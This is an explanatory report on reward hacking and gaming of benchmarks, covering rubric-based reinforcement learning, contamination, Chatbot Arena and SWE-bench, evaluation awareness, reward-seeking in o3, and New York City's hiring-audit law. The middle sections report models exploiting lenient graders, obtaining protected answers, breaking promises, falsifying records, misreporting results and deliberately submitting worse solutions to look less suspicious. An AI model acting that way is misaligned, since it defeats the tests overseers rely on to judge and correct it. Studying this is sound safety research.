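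The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with the pass-or-fail verdicts of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. On macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives passes and fails equal weight, the three panel models reached 79 to 81 out of 100, similar to the agreement between human graders on comparable tests. The weak verifier reached 76 in medicine and 75 in science. But the strong verifier reached 80 in both, the same as the panel, so some of the exploitation recorded in its runs may be the panel's mistakes. The gap between the weak verifier and the others is much harder to attribute to such mistakes.

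### When the verifier misapplies the rubric

To find out how the verifiers went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases in which a verifier newly credited a criterion that the panel unanimously rejected. GPT-5.4 described the logical fault in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
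|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names fever and a spreading rash as warning signs | Names only fever |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | Tells the patient not to drive | Mentions that the drug causes drowsiness |
| Matching the topic but not the exact claim | 29.4% | States that the drug raises potassium levels | Mentions that the drug affects the body's salts |

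The first error is surprising because the grading instructions told every verifier to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both. That mix barely changed during training, so the model did not seem to move on to new kinds of tricks.

In all of these cases, a vague answer that touches on many topics scores nearly as well as a precise one. A lenient verifier gives the same score to "affects the body's salts" and "raises potassium", though a doctor would see a big difference between them, since high potassium can stop the heart.

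These runs can't show directly that a particular flaw causes a particular change in the model, because a real verifier has many flaws at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced specific flaws on purpose. They added a bonus to the score for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and separately recorded the score without the bonus. In six of eight combinations of feature and task, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. A model trained on medical conversations without a bonus improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench, but one trained with a bonus for self-praise fell to 36.1. Models learned to exploit a feature sooner when that feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because ordinary training was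 also making it more common.

Some inaccurate verifiers do less damage than this. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of verifiers and found that a verifier's accuracy, measured from 0 to 1 by its agreement with three frontier models, did not reliably predict the outcome of training. On hard HealthBench questions, Gemma 4 26B had an agreement of 0.76 and was one of the best verifiers to train with. It cost about 45 cents per thousand tasks, compared with $133 for one of the frontier models. Qwen3 8B had about the same agreement, but the model trained with it scored lower than the untrained model.

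This fits the finding about planted flaws, since a verifier's mistakes matter when the model can find and exploit them, and an average over a fixed set of answers doesn't measure whether it can. But Plesner and colleagues judged the trained models on rubrics too. Their results suggest that a cheap verifier can be good enough to raise a rubric score, but they don't show whether the answers improved in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

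### When the verifier is right and the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this second possibility by asking the three panel models to compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without it. The trained model was the medical model from the strong-verifier run, where misapplied criteria were least of a problem. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

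The judges without a rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved only completeness, which is what the rubrics mostly measured. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

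The wording of the judges' instructions may have widened the gap. Under them, judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness and score an answer listing many items with several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalises what the trained model had learned to do. The result was also milder on HealthBench's prompts, where the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of the 718 prompts for which both sets of judges reached a majority. Each of the three judges still favoured the untrained model, and overall quality declined in all four training runs, though only slightly for science with the strong verifier.

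No human doctors compared the two models' answers, and the earlier check against experts covered individual criteria in answers by older models, so it provides little evidence about the panel's overall preferences. A panel of models can also miss the same errors as the verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes an experiment in which models trained with judges that reason before grading learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger reference judge. Here, the panel without a rubric judged the trained model's answers unfavorably, so they evidently hadn't fooled it completely.

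### Why rubrics reward saying more

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what rubrics usually reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward the absence of something, such as a false statement or an invented rule, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither category. The split was less lopsided in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, at 76.1% to 22.5%.

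Some imbalance in a rubric is hard to avoid, because an expert can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might mislead. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing such defects before training starts.

A rubric might have nine criteria of the form "states X" and one that reads "contains no false claim", all with equal weight. An answer that states eight of the nine facts but includes a false claim scores 0.8, while an answer that states only six but is accurate scores 0.7. GRPO will make answers like the first more likely. The first answer can also add more false claims without lowering its score, because it has already lost the only point for accuracy. If the accuracy criterion had a weight of 3, the accurate answer would score higher, 0.75 to 0.67, but someone would have to decide in advance how many missing facts are as bad as a false claim.

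As expected from this example, the trained medical model met more of the inclusion criteria (42.5% by weight, up from 27.6%), while its score on the absence criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly varied with the criteria met. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

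OpenAI has run into the same problem in testing. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company now adjusts HealthBench scores for length because longer answers have more opportunities to meet criteria. GPT-5.1's answers are on average 45% longer than GPT-5's, and it scores higher than GPT-5 before the adjustment (64.2 to 63.1) but lower afterward (50.9 to 57.7).

This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They did not train a model on a more balanced rubric to see whether the damage disappeared. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a more direct experiment, which points to a somewhat different cause, adding up the scores for each criterion. When the reward is a sum, an answer that misses the crucial decision can make up the lost points by meeting easy, less important criteria.

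Its researchers also trained a small model on medical rubrics, then scored it on physicians' criteria that it had not trained on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. That score fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while the score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. In reply to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria that applied.

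They then sorted the training criteria into groups, without changing their wording, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 34.9, averaged over three training runs. Halving the maximum answer length brought it only to 27.1, and changing the criteria's weights didn't help. So the problem was neither answer length alone nor the wording of the criteria.

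The researchers saw the incentive before training the model, by editing its answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

This is better causal evidence than a correlation, but grouping recovered only about a third of the loss in medicine and much less in science. The two explanations are also compatible. In the example with ten criteria, the false claim is rewarded both because only one criterion counts against it and because eight facts can outweigh that criterion.

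### Detecting the problem without a panel

Running three frontier models on every criterion throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper diagnostic, the *self-internalization gap*, which requires only the model in training. It uses the probability that a language model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) it might write next. From these probabilities, researchers can calculate how likely the model is to write any given answer.

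They put the rubric in the prompt and have the model write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate the probability the same model assigns to those answers when the prompt includes the rubric and when it contains only the question. The gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it. Suppose the typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is ln(0.40) − ln(0.50), or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.48, the gap shrinks to about −0.04, which means the model now answers almost as if it could see the rubric.

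Answers written with the rubric in view are a useful target because they are far better than the model's ordinary answers. On the medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 with the rubric in view and 0.25 without it, and training with the weak verifier never brought the ordinary answers close to 0.75. The answers written with the rubric in view also stayed good throughout training, so a shrinking gap between the two reflects improvement in the ordinary answers. Tricks that only fool the verifier presumably don't narrow that gap.

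In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak verifiers, the gap and the panel's score stopped improving at the same point, partway through training. The verifier's own score peaked at or near the end of every run, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen no reason to stop training earlier.

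The gap can't show that a rubric is incomplete, because it measures how closely the model's answers resemble answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept shrinking until the end, yet the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. The same limit probably applies to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a model directly on its own rubric-informed answers. This removes the verifier and its mistakes, but the rubric's omissions still affect what the model learns.

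## What happens to benchmarks and safety tests once they become targets?

A benchmark can become a target even if nobody trains a model on its scores. Customers and journalists compare models by their published results, so a developer gains from a high score whether or not the model has improved. The score can rise because the test questions were in the training data, or because the developer published only the best of several results or adapted the model to graders' tastes. Many models can also now recognise a test, and some adjust their behaviour to what the test appears to reward.

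### Contamination

Test-set contamination means that a model has seen a benchmark's questions or answers before the test, or finds the answers during it. This can happen without cheating, because developers train models on text from the public web, where people discuss benchmarks. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how it happened to BrowseComp, a test of whether a model can find obscure information online. BrowseComp's answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and software discussion pages, so a model that searches the web during the test can find them. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the protected answers.

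A contaminated score mixes ability with memory. Suppose a model could solve 60% of a benchmark's questions unaided but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It will score 68% and beat a rival that solves 65% without having seen any of the answers.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that started in 2023, avoids a fixed answer key. Anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their matches. If two models have scores A and B, the expected chance that the first wins a vote is

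P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025, while no academic laboratory appeared to be testing any models privately.

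Choosing the highest of several noisy scores overstates quality, because the top score is usually partly due to luck. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

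The identical copies' scores had margins of error of roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Real differences between versions would raise the winner's score further, but that part of the gain would reflect voters' preferences. The researchers also simulated the practice, but their paper reports gains that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

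Companies can also tune a model to the voters. A developer that serves its own model to the site receives every prompt users type in that model's contests, so the companies whose models appear most often learn most about what voters ask. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) together accounted for 29.7%. To measure the effect of this data, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures of Arena data and other examples, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for its performance on other tasks.

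That experiment shows how much a developer could gain, but not that any particular company trained this way. Some of the gain may be real, because a model that answers Arena users better may serve similar customers better too. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began investigating it after noticing that one of their models appeared in few contests. They disclose this, and the test with identical copies doesn't depend on their view of the site's policies.

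### How SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

Programming tests seem harder to game than votes, because a program either works or doesn't. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. For each bug, the model gets a description and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its patch (its change to the code) passes a set of hidden tests, most of them written by the people who originally fixed the bug.

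OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. The company had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept the 500 that seemed fair. Developers soon reported scores on it with nearly every major release. But in February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores, and it asked other developers to stop too.

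One reason was that the tests rejected correct work. OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | They demand one particular implementation |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | They check features the description never mentions |
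| Other | 5.1% | Various |

For example, one set of tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation". The bug report didn't mention that name, so a working fix that gave the function a different name failed the tests.

About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. If they were all impossible, a model could legitimately score at most about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI judged the faulty problems extremely difficult or impossible, so a model could still solve a few legitimately. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. The highest scores partly measured what the model had already seen, as with the faulty answer key described earlier.

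OpenAI then tested whether three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized any of the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. The test confirmed that the models had been exposed to the benchmark, but it didn't measure how many points the exposure added to each model's score.

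OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which had longer tasks and fewer signs of contamination. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. Automated agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

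If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes only sound tasks can score at most 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10.3% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may have been undeserved. The engineers' most common complaint, affecting 9.4% of all tasks, was that the tests checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes. Some faults therefore raised scores while others lowered them, and a model's total score isn't enough to tell which kind affected it more.

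Even a sound set of tests covers only part of what programmers want from a patch. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of the 12 SWE-bench Verified projects without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge. The adjustment was needed because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had merged. Some of the rejected AI patches were merely badly written, but others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the bug.

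The models in that comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. They also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. The result therefore shows that a score of 60% was a poor guide to how many bugs a project could hand over to the models, not that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The research organisation Epoch AI says SWE-bench Verified mostly tests simple fixes in a few well-known projects, and its page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

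### What benchmark designers leave undefined

SWE-bench Verified at least had a clear task. Many benchmarks start with a vaguer target, which makes it hard to tell whether a rising score means progress. In *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and recorded how each defined, sampled and scored what it was meant to test.

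Of the 445 benchmarks, 21.8% did not define the property they measured. Among those that did, the reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Only about four benchmarks in ten therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

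The review makes eight recommendations. Designers should define the property precisely and state what they are leaving out. If the property has several components, they should measure each separately. They should also test whether anything else affects the score. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, so a model could produce the right answer but lose the point because of its layout. Letting the model retry the format would help distinguish formatting errors from wrong answers.

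More than a quarter of the benchmarks in the review relied at least partly on material that was easy to get. The review's example is AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it may be a poor guide to how the model handles problems with larger numbers. The review therefore also recommends random or stratified sampling from a defined range of tasks. It asks designers who reuse an older dataset to report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.

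When two of the reviewers classified the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). A judgement such as whether a definition is "contested" leaves room for disagreement, so the review's percentages are better read as approximate. The review covers published conference benchmarks, so it doesn't show how carefully companies design their private tests.

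### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is a separate problem for safety tests. These tests are meant to measure how a model behaves in ordinary use, but it may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Benchmarks on subjects like chemistry differ in that the right answers are the same whether or not the model recognizes the test.

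Models have learned to recognize tests without anyone deliberately teaching them to. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked this during part of o3's training, before any safety training. The share of safety tests in which the model wrote that it was in a safety test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model outside the scenario in the prompt.

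A model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to whether it is thinking about the grader. In one test, o3 could falsify records to avoid a penalty. Between the end of one training phase and the released model, the share of runs with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned not to mention the grader.

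In Anthropic's audits, an investigator instead uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model scores how far awareness of a test influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the level at which awareness had shaped a choice, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic's published account for giving little idea of how the choices changed. The 43% could include transcripts in which the model became more cautious under test as well as ones in which it became more reckless.

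*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared safety tests with similar decisions in production, meaning real use. In both, an agent in the middle of a long task meets something like a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in production, which is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when they know someone is watching.

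The gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the test was checking. That is only a correlation, so the researchers changed what the models believed. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the test's objective moved the rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, an article by a company founder about the experiment, reports a swing of up to 74 points.

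A model could score lower on a test because it guesses wrongly what the test measures. Suppose an agent has to finish a report and finds that one file is off limits. If it thinks the task tests persistence, it may look for a way around the restriction, even though it would have stopped and asked if it were working for a real employer. OpenAI's study of metagaming describes a similar mistake, in which a model correctly recognises a safety test but concludes that following every instruction is the rewarded behaviour.

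This makes low safety scores ambiguous as well as high ones, because part of the score reflects how well the model guesses the examiner's intention. Telling every model the objective would remove the guesswork, but the test would then show how the model behaves when it has just been reminded what to do. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and production directly. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a separate OpenAI method for previewing a model's behaviour in realistic conversations.

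A small experiment on a newer model seems to contradict the finding that simply announcing a test changes little. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task designed to give the model an easy chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence reduced the cheating rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

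The two results may be compatible. The added sentence announced a test and also hinted that the test was about behaviour rather than completing the task. The models also differ, and the effect may be new with Fable 5.2. peralice did the work in a couple of days, in one environment, and calls it very tentative.

### Models that side with the grader

A model that cares about the grader's verdict will behave well in a safety test if it guesses correctly that the grader wants good behaviour. From the outside, it looks the same as a model that behaves well because its developer wants it to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell these models apart by making the model believe that the grader and the developer want different things.

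The researchers trained two copies of a capable model on thousands of invented memos, articles and training manuals. From these documents, one copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The second learned the reverse. The researchers used training because the model might have disbelieved the same claims in a prompt or taken them for a test. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what leadership wants, never how AI models behave, so that the model couldn't imitate an example.

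Both copies then did a coding task in which they first had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. The task was impossible to complete without it. The researchers ran this on an early and a late version of o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
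|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For most of their comparisons they express such a difference as a gap in log-odds:

Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it, and p₂ is the rate when they swap sides. The measure stays sensitive to differences even when a rate is already close to 0 or 100%. For the promise, the gap is about 0.7 in the early version and 4.2 in the late one.

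The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on who it thought was rewarding it. Before it had read the documents, it broke the promise about as often as when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

To check that the effect wasn't limited to honesty, Højmark and colleagues repeated the procedure with trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law in three separate pairings, and tested four versions of o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training in all three. Its choices between the other parties changed much less. This is evidence against the explanation that later versions just absorbed the documents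 better.

The method usually identified the right party when the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or the company's leadership. But for the model trained to please users, it slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The growth in o3 was also clear on some coding tasks and uncertain on others. Since these versions of o3 had no safety training, the figures don't apply to the o3 that the public used.

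Still, training on rewards encourages a model to learn this habit, because working out what the grader rewards helps in almost any task, whether the reward comes from a rubric or from software tests. Models that researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests sided with the grader far more. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, beliefs about the grader's preferred style shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points before such training and 86 after.

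Recently released or tested models also exploit their evaluations. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which METR, an independent evaluator, detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Even an imperfect score doesn't rule out cheating. Højmark and colleagues also describe a case in which Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect one might look suspicious.

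### Can a flawed benchmark still rank models?

One defence of imperfect benchmarks is that most users only want to know which model is better. If 82 of 500 tasks are impossible for everyone, every model loses about 16 points and the order stays the same. Maintainers' verdicts on AI-written patches give this defence some support. The tests exaggerated how good the patches were, but over about a year of model releases, the rate at which maintainers accepted patches rose along with the benchmark score. The acceptance rate rose roughly 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the score, though that estimate is shaky, and the difference is no longer statistically significant if the comparison includes only models that set records when they came out.

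Convergent validity, or agreement between benchmarks, can also support a ranking, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the benchmarks should share a signal beyond the errors specific to each. ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena, but it draws on the same kind of prompts, so a model tuned to Arena users would do well on both. Two coding benchmarks built from public projects could similarly agree if the same developers had trained models on both sets of projects.

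The defence is weakest for models with similar scores, which are the ones buyers most often need to choose between. Even with 500 tasks, the chance selection of tasks can easily move a score by two points, so a lead that small means little. Many benchmarks no longer separate the top models. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores had bunched together. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, the rate was 42.9%.

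Errors that affect some models more than others can also reverse their ranking. Contamination depends on each developer's training data, and private testing helped only the companies that had access to it. The maintainers judged GPT-5's code noticeably worse than that of Anthropic's models, a difference the benchmark's pass-or-fail tests couldn't measure.

Safety tests are more exposed to this, because models differ in how well they recognise a test. On the honeypot benchmark that peralice's group is building, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30%. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, it exploited the flaw. It had also misreported the numbers in its own solution in some honeypot attempts that had looked honest. peralice's impression is that the two models lie, overclaim and take advantage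 of weak graders about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 is mainly better at avoiding the obvious traps. The evidence is thin, but if that impression is right, the ranking measured how well the models spot a honeypot.

Some decisions also depend on how capable a model is, not on whether it beats a competitor. For example, OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to help track coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out what the company does when a model becomes dangerously capable. A warning could come too late if the tests understate a model's ability by rejecting correct patches, or too early if memorised answers inflate its score.

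## What did New York City's bias audits of hiring tools measure?

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. Because the law requires the audit, employers can't drop it even if it measures the wrong thing, whereas OpenAI could stop reporting SWE-bench Verified once it lost confidence in that benchmark.

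The City Council passed the law in 2021, after years of campaigning by civil rights advocates who had first wanted to regulate the city's own algorithms. It bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

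In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find and concluded that the audits show much less than early news coverage had suggested. According to that coverage, companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

### How "bias" became a table of ratios

The law requires auditors to test for disparate impact, which in American law means that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Under the city's rules, auditors measure this with an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. They calculate a ratio for each sex, for each of seven racial and ethnic groups, and for each combination of the two, so an audit can contain 23 ratios. They don't have to examine age, disability, pregnancy or religion.

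An impact ratio compares outcomes without accounting for who was qualified. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of the men and 80 of the women could do the job well, and the tool advances 50 of each. The ratio is a perfect 1, but the tool has rejected at least 30 capable women and perhaps no capable men. A low ratio may also reflect a difference between the applicants rather than a fault in the tool. Auditors could tell these cases apart only if they knew who would have performed well, and they rarely do.

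The ratio also covers only the tool's step in hiring, so it doesn't show whether recruiters correct the tool's choices or make them worse. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes the required tests as a minimum, and some auditors added criteria of their own.

### A pass mark the law does not contain

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that figure and may keep using the tool unless another anti-discrimination law prohibits it.

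The number 0.8 comes from federal guidelines on employee selection. Under their four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, calls this "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.8 invites scrutiny but doesn't prove discrimination, and an employer with a higher ratio can still be sued.

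Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners for *Auditing Work*, and nine described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address because clients needed it. The EEOC or a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published ratio below four-fifths, such as 0.7, against those clients.

One auditor went further and declared that tools had "passed" its standards, even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed any standard. The ratio stands in for bias, and the 0.8 threshold for a decision the city never made about how much disparity is acceptable.

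### Which tools the law covers

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the DCWP's rules, a tool does this if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means.

Whether a tool meets these conditions depends as much on how the employer uses it as on the software. If an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and an interview and a work sample 30% each, the law covers its use of the tool. A second employer that buys the same tool but gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each needs no audit. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that an applicant could be assessed by the same software at two companies and have the law's protection at only one. Each employer decides whether it is covered, and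 applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

Groves and colleagues trace this narrow scope to lobbying. They read the 46 public comments submitted in the final round of rule-making in January 2023. Software vendors and hiring platforms mostly complained that the law was too broad, and one platform wanted to replace independent auditors with internal teams. Civil society groups asked the city to delete the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to exempt themselves, but the city kept it, as industry had asked. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted also said vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

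Groves and colleagues conclude that lobbying narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. Some of these researchers belonged to organisations that had submitted comments, so they weren't neutral. The comments show that industry asked for a narrower definition, and the city adopted one, though it may have had other reasons for doing so.

### From average scores to the median

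Many hiring tools only score applicants, and the employer decides what to do with the scores. The DCWP's first draft required auditors to divide each group's average score by the highest group's average. One weakness is that the ratio depends on where the scale starts. If two groups average 40 and 50, the ratio is 0.8. If the vendor adds 100 points to everyone's score, the ratio rises to 140 / 150, or 0.93, although the applicants' ranking doesn't change.

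The final rules use the median score of all the applicants instead:

impact ratio = share of the group scoring above the median / highest such share for any group

Adding points to every score no longer changes the result. But Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that neither method reliably detects bias, because each reduces the whole range of scores to one comparison. They worked at Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits.

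In one of their examples, two groups have normally distributed scores with an average of 50, but the standard deviation is 6 in the first group and 14 in the second. The averages are the same and half of each group is above the median, so both methods give a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only people who score above 65, about 14% of the second group qualify but only 0.6% of the first, a ratio of 0.04. If the cutoff is 45 instead, the first group has the advantage, with 80% qualifying compared with 64% of the second.

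Filippi and colleagues also examined scores for 77,460 real applicants from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and used a cut-off of 50 out of 100. They compared the ratio at the median with the ratio at that cut-off, by sex and by ethnicity, which gave 20 comparisons. In four of them, one ratio was below 0.8 for some group and the other was not:

| Model | Group | Ratio of averages | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's cut-off |
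|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 |

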